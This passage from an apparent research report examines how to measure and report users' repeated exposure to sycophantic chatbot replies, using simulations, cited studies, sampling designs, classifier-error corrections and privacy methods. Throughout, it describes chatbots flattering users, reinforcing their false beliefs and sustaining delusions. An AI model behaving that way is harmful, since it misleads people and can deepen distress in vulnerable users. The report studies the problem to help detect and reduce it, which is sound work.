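The comparison could change if users are suspicious. When the simulated user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate its rate of sycophancy, π, false certainty became much rarer. The risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards because frequent flattery is easy to detect. For such users, a rate of 80% could be less dangerous than one of 40%. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence also lowered the risk for unsuspecting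 users but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still select facts that suited the user.

The simulation assumes a single question with a right answer, a fixed π, and a user who never gives up and hears no evidence from anyone else. A real user who asks about 20 different subjects might never get 12 extra replies supporting the same false belief. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the general pattern does not depend strongly on them. The model shows how sycophancy could produce unequal harm, but its percentages are not estimates for real users.

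Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a related result about many users who each form a hypothesis and then receive examples that the chatbot has chosen to fit it. Average confidence in each hypothesis stays the same across these users, so a survey of average beliefs would find no change, even though each user becomes more and more certain of the hypothesis they happened to start with.

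Their experiment with 557 people also shows that sycophancy can keep people from seeing evidence that they are wrong. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. A chatbot then showed them two more sequences, and they could revise their guess after each one. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the sequences were randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points, presumably because many of the sequences contradicted people's guesses.

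In this game, one counterexample can refute a guess that many examples seemed to confirm. Heavy users who get sycophantic responses at a low rate have many chances to be corrected this way, while a user who gets them 80% of the time has few. This is a reason to think that the same number of sycophantic responses does more harm when few other responses come between them. But everyday disputes rarely have such decisive counterexamples, so a single frank reply may do less to correct someone.

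### Distress may come before the exposure

People who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more often and ask it for more reassurance. Emotional messages may also draw more agreement from the model (*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, 2026). High exposure to sycophancy could then be a result of distress rather than its cause.

In the earlier example where a quarter of the users in crisis were badly affected by sycophancy, half of the badly affected users were in crisis, compared with 1.5% of the other users. This difference doesn't show that sycophancy caused any of the crises, because the figures would be the same if every crisis had begun before the person first used the chatbot.

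Random assignment solves this problem because distress can't influence which chatbot a person gets. The randomised trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues therefore show that a chatbot's behaviour can change people's attitudes. But neither trial found that sycophantic or relationship-seeking behaviour reduced emotional wellbeing, so they can't establish whether sycophancy causes the severe cases.

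Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the direction of influence between chatbot and user in those cases. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, they analysed chat histories from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They tested whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. A model with influence in both directions fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

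Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, with a half-life of 0.81 turns compared with 0.46 for users' influence on the chatbot. On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp increases in delusion and chatbots then keep them going.

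In the model, the effects of closely spaced messages add up. The influence of one delusional reply on the user falls by about 58% with each turn, so an unbroken run of them can have up to 1.7 times the direct influence of a single reply, measured in log-odds. The same replies scattered among many harmless ones would hardly add up. This supports the view that repetition makes things worse, but only over a few turns. The model doesn't show how exposure builds up over weeks.

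Prediction is also weaker evidence than an experiment. A worsening episode could lead both the user and the chatbot to write more delusional messages, in ways the message labels don't capture. Mehta and colleagues rejected an experiment because deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical. A company could avoid this problem by giving a random half of its users a less sycophantic model and comparing how people with signs of distress fare in each half.

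Repeated validation may make distress worse even if the distress usually comes first. A company would have reason to act if it learned that a quarter of its users in crisis were badly affected, whichever came first.

### Some validation is appropriate

Deserved reassurance is not sycophancy, but users disagree about how to tell them apart. In the Reddit discussions collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a self-identified mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming style. Others linked the style to principles of psychotherapy, and another user disputed that link.

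Affirmation has benefits in the moment. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but not significantly higher for informativeness. A count of sycophantic responses omits these benefits, so it can't measure the net effect on a user.

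A chatbot can comfort someone without endorsing what they did. When Cheng and colleagues varied the style of a reply separately from its content, endorsement affected people's belief that they were right and their willingness to repair the conflict, but warmth had no significant effect on either. Moore and colleagues point out that therapy also requires the ability to challenge a client. But Mehta and colleagues note that bluntly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

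### A threshold can create a vulnerable group

The threshold of five sycophantic responses a week is a convention, and no study has found that harm begins there. An analyst who chooses a threshold after seeing the data can find a vulnerable group that doesn't exist. In the uniform case, an analyst who sets it at three would label about 100 users "highly exposed", although everyone has the same 1% rate. Comparing many subgroups creates the same risk. Across 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

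A cut-off can easily produce a worrying percentage, as one result from Kirk and colleagues shows. They estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot, and their sadness at the end of each week's conversations, rose or fell over the month. In 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. But sorting people by whether each trend rose or fell always gives four groups, and if both trends were random noise around zero, about a quarter of people would land in each.

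Their comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because such noise should affect both groups equally. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the dependency pattern. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of the first group and 21% of the second showed the pattern.

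An analyst can guard against this problem by choosing the threshold and subgroups in advance, then checking the result in a later week. In the concentrated case, thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 would all identify about 1,000 users, and nearly all of those users would reach the threshold again if their rates stayed the same. In the uniform case, about one in 1,000 of the users who reached three would do so again the next week.

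## How should conversations be sampled and reported so that repeated exposure can be seen?

Careful labels are expensive, so a company has to choose which responses to label. Suppose it can afford 10,000 labels for one week of the concentrated case, in which 1,000 of the 100,000 users have an 80% sycophancy rate and everyone else has 0.2%. Which responses it should label depends on whether it wants to estimate the average rate or the number of users with sustained exposure.

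### Many users or whole weeks

If the company labels 10,000 responses drawn at random from the week's two million, it can estimate the average to within about ±0.2 percentage points. But each response has only a 1 in 200 chance of selection, so a given user has about a 0.45% chance of appearing in the sample more than once. Four or five of the 1,000 badly affected users would appear more than once, and only about three would have two responses labelled sycophantic.

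Those three users are still a useful hint, because the expected number in the uniform case is 0.05. But we can't tell from two labels whether someone received two sycophantic responses that week or twenty. The hint also disappears on a large service. With 100 million users and the same proportions, a random sample of 10,000 responses would contain, on average, fewer than one user who appears twice.

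The company could instead label all 20 responses from each of 500 random users. The margin of error on the average widens to about ±0.7 points, but the sample should include about five badly affected users, each with a full week of labeled responses. If it includes exactly five, the 95% interval for their number in the population is about 430 to 2,300. This design works equally well for 100,000 users or 100 million.

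The company can also choose something in between:

| How the 10,000 labels are spent | Margin on the average rate | Badly affected users in the sample | Of these, with at least two sycophantic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random responses | ±0.2 points | 95 | 3 |
| 2 responses from each of 5,000 users | ±0.25 points | 50 | 32 |
| 5 responses from each of 2,000 users | ±0.4 points | 20 | 20 |
| All 20 responses from each of 500 users | ±0.7 points | 5 | 5 |

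Sampling five responses per user looks like the best compromise, but only because the two rates, 80% and 0.2%, are so far apart. The company would learn little from five labels about a heavy user who gets 210 responses a week, 2% of them sycophantic. To count how many sycophantic responses a person received in a week, the company needs to label every response that person received that week.

OpenAI has already drawn two of these kinds of sample for other purposes. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, and up to six messages from each user in a separate group of about 130,000. Researchers could run a sycophancy classifier on the second sample to estimate how much rates differ between users. They couldn't use it to measure weekly exposure, because a user's messages could come from any time in a period of more than 14 months.

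### Screening first, then following up users

A two-stage design uses an inexpensive classifier to choose which conversations to label carefully. Epidemiologists call this two-phase or double sampling. As *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* explains, investigators classify everyone with an imperfect test, recheck some with an accurate one, and use the second set of results to correct the first.

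Screening is efficient when cases are rare. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a language model screened hospital notes, of which 1.1–1.7% involved self-harm. It kept 5–6.5% of the notes and caught 97–98% of the self-harm cases, which made up 21–27% of the notes it kept.

Suppose the company runs a cheap classifier on all two million responses. The classifier catches 90% of the sycophantic ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and its errors are independent. The company selects every user with at least three flags, which includes all 1,000 badly affected users and about 880 others. It then uses its 10,000 careful labels to check every response from the week for 250 selected users and 250 users chosen at random from the rest.

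| Group | Users | Followed up | Found with at least 5 | Users that each one represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the screen | 1,880 | 250 | 133 | 7.5 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 98,120 | 250 | 0 | 392 | 0 |

Of the 500 followed-up users, 133 have sustained exposure. Without the weights in the fifth column, that would suggest a rate of 27% among all users instead of 1%. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations, avoids this mistake by never pooling its enriched and proportional samples to calculate a rate.

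The comparison group is there to find users the screen missed, and it causes most of the remaining uncertainty. The selected group alone gives an estimate of about 890 to 1,110 people. But finding no cases among 250 users the screen did not select is compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate of up to 1.2% among all unselected users, or nearly 1,200 more people. The two-stage design therefore gives a much better lower limit than a simple sample of 500 users but hardly improves the upper limit.

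With the same 5,000 labels, the company can lower the upper limit by sampling five responses from each of 1,000 comparison users instead of 20 from each of 250. If it finds nobody with a high rate, the limit drops to about 290 missed people with rates near 80%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) shows how large such a comparison group can be when a model does the checking. The study looked for pregnancies in about five million police reports of road crashes. A word search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model checked them all. The model also checked a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports, so each pregnancy it found there represents about ten among all unflagged reports.

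Phang and colleagues also used a screen, but without this check. Their broad classifiers first looked for themes such as loneliness. A specific classifier ran only if a related broad one had returned yes; otherwise, the researchers recorded a no. Running the specific classifiers on a random sample of the skipped conversations would have shown how many cues the screen missed.

Phang and colleagues' choice of users is closer to what a study of repeated exposure needs. They followed heavy users of voice mode and compared them with randomly selected voice users. A company knows how much each account is used without reading any chats, so it can sample heavy users at a higher rate and then weight the results to correct for this. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group may not be noticeable when researchers average or sample across a whole platform.

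### When classifier errors add up for one user

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of non-sycophantic responses can create false cases of sustained exposure, but it should create almost none if its errors are independent. The false flags would then be spread across users like the sycophantic responses in the uniform case, where only 0.14 of 100,000 users are expected to reach five such responses.

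Now suppose the errors depend on how people write. The classifier wrongly flags half the harmless responses to the 2% of users who write affectionate role-play, and makes no errors for anyone else. It still wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses overall, but nearly all of those 2,000 users appear to have sustained exposure. In the concentrated case, the company would count about 2,970 people with sustained exposure instead of 1,000, and two-thirds of them would be false positives.

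Missed responses can follow a pattern too. If the classifier misses a random 20% of sycophantic responses, a badly affected user still has about 13 flagged responses instead of 16, and the count of such users stays near 1,000. If it misses every sycophantic response to a fifth of these users, perhaps because they write in a language it handles poorly, the count omits 200 people.

The usual check of a classifier would not show whether its errors are independent or recur for the same people, because a random set of 1,000 harmless responses would contain about ten false flags either way. The company therefore needs people to read a user's full week of conversations, count the sycophantic responses and compare their count with the classifier's. The two-stage design already does this for the users the screen selected. The readers should be independent of the classifier, since a second model with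 the same blind spot would repeat its errors.

For responses, a standard formula corrects the measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of sycophantic responses that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other responses that it leaves unflagged. With a measured rate of 1.99%, a specificity of 99% and perfect sensitivity, the corrected rate is 1%.

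The accuracy of the correction depends on how well specificity is estimated. If the company estimates it from 1,000 human-labelled harmless responses, the uncertainty in that estimate alone adds a margin of about ±0.6 points to a corrected rate of 1%. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 points would take about 38,000 labelled harmless responses. Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide the human labels between harmless and sycophantic responses. For a measured rate of 2% and equal false-positive and false-negative rates, they recommend checking about 49 harmless responses for every sycophantic one.

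For a behaviour this rare, a classifier may not improve the estimate of the average. By their formula, a classifier with 99% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. The classifier is mainly useful for searching millions of responses to find the people worth following up.

The same formula works for users if sensitivity and specificity are also measured per user. In the role-play example, the classifier's user-level specificity is about 98%, and using it in the formula brings the measured 2.97% back to 1%, which the response-level specificity of 99% would not do.

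Lee and colleagues assume that the classifier's error rates for sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses are the same in the validation set and in the real data, though the share of sycophantic responses may differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a difference in these error rates can bias the result without its proposed diagnostics detecting it. A company should therefore validate the classifier separately by topic and writing style, and again when a new chatbot model changes how replies sound.

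### Linking sessions to people

To count exposure, a company has to connect a person's sessions, but it doesn't need to keep the text. An automated classifier can label each response as it arrives and update the account's weekly counts of all responses and sycophantic ones. Phang and colleagues similarly linked conversations to internal user identifiers and stored only the classifiers' categories. The counts are still sensitive, since a record of 16 flattering replies in a week may be a clue to the person's state of mind.

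The timing of a count affects which chats it includes. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A study that starts a year later would miss most chats of both kinds. A weekly count could include them, but the company would first have to decide whether its privacy rules allow it to use them to measure sycophancy.

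Missing chats matter most if badly affected people delete more than others. Someone who has four sessions a week, each with five responses, receives about 16 sycophantic responses if 80% are sycophantic. If they delete two sessions, about eight remain, still above the threshold, but if they delete three, only about four remain and the person will usually drop out of the count.

Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, logged-out users, banned accounts, people who said they were under 18 and people who opted out of model training. These exclusions protect users, but the sample can't show how many teenagers are exposed. A company should at least publish the share of traffic that each exclusion removes.

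Counting by account can also misstate how often individual people are exposed. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of accounts to exceed the number of people somewhat, because one person may have several. Splitting a person's responses across accounts hides repeated exposure, as splitting them across IP addresses does. Shared accounts can make exposure look more concentrated than it is, because they combine several people's responses. If four people share an account, each gets 20 responses a week, and 1% of responses are sycophantic, the account has about a 0.13% chance of reaching five sycophantic responses in a week, almost a thousand times the chance for each person alone. A company could ask a sample of users whether they share an account or have another one, and publish the results with and without those who do.

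Some people also join or leave during the week. A new user with an 80% rate who joins with two days left would get about six responses and have a 66% chance of reaching five. Starting each new user's seven days at their first message solves this. When the company measures exposure in later weeks, it should still count people who left as part of the original group, and report how many stopped using the chatbot.

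### Publishing totals without publishing histories

The simplest safe thing to publish is a table of how many users received 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–9 and 10 or more sycophantic responses, perhaps broken down by how much they used the chatbot. Nobody needs to read a conversation to produce it. But readers can still identify people in small groups, so Chatterji and colleagues published no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

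That rule can also prevent a company from publishing the most important number, the count of users with sustained exposure. In a sample of 2,500 users from the concentrated case, only about 25 would be counted. The company would need to sample about 10,000 users to reach 100.

Differential privacy is an alternative. A release is differentially private if adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The company achieves differential privacy by adding random noise to the results.

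Differential privacy can protect individual conversations or whole users. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that groups chatbot conversations and publishes differentially private summaries of the groups. It protects each conversation separately and leaves protecting whole users as an open problem. For someone with 50 conversations, the guaranteed limit on privacy loss, ε, could be 50 times as high. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of the method on requests for its Nano Banana image generator.

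The US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the guidelines recommend protecting each user's data as a whole as the safest default, and limiting how much data each user can contribute.

Whole-user protection is much easier to provide for a table of exposure than for summaries of text. Each user belongs to exactly one row, so removing a user changes one count by one, however many conversations they had. With ε = 1, standard Laplace noise would stay within ±3 users 95% of the time, so a published count of 1,000 badly affected users would hardly change.

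Publishing every week weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up for people who appear each time. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would need 52 times as much noise, or about ±156 users a week. A group of 1,000 would still be clearly visible, and the noise would be negligible on a service with 100 million users.

Summaries of what people talked about pose a greater privacy risk. Anthropic's Clio, which Sharma and colleagues used, removes personal details, groups similar conversations, drops small groups and has a model check the summaries. In tests reported in *Clio* (2024), about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes attacks that extract private information from the summaries that such a system produces. A company can publish how many users are affected without publishing descriptions of their chats.

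### What developers already track across sessions

OpenAI already connects some information between a user's conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning off memory does not disable safety features that may use such context.

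In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. As with its 2025 figures on poor replies, OpenAI did not publish the before-and-after rates. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

Like OpenAI's flags for distress, these notes describe the user, not the sycophancy of ChatGPT's replies. To measure sycophancy, OpenAI would have to label the replies and count the sycophantic ones for each account.

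Two other features alert people outside the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which automated systems and trained reviewers may notify someone the user has nominated. NPR (2026) found the feature hard to discover, and OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. The other feature can alert parents about their teenagers. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Because the accounts were new, the test can't show how the alerts work for a teenager with months of history.

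Alerts also need to be more accurate than measurements. In the role-play example, two-thirds of the users above the threshold were false cases. A company that knew its error rates could still correct the total to 1,000, but if it sent an alert about each of these users, two out of three alerts would be wrong.

### What to report

The table lists what a company would need to publish for readers to judge repeated exposure. The example describes a sample from the concentrated case, assuming four sessions of five responses per user and perfect labels.

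| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What was labelled and how it was grouped | Single responses, grouped by session and account |
| Period | Dates and length, and how new users were treated | Seven days, all users active throughout |
| Threshold | Chosen before seeing the data, with others for comparison | At least 5 sycophantic responses; also 1, 3 and 10 |
| Number of users | Sampled and total, with exclusions | 2,500 of 100,000, none excluded |
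| Per-response rate | Sycophantic responses out of all responses | 1.0% |
| Per-session rate | Sessions with at least one | 2.0% |
| Per-user rate | Users at or above each threshold | At least 1: 4.9%; at least 3, 5 or 10: 1.0% each |
| Exposure of the top 1% | Their share of sycophantic responses, the share expected by chance and their average count | 80%, against 10.5% by chance; 16 each |
| Interval clustered by user | 95% interval for the per-response rate, and one for the per-user rate | 0.68% to 1.32% per response; 0.68% to 1.47% for users with at least 5 |
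| Classifier error | Sensitivity and specificity for responses and for users, with the number of each checked | None assumed |
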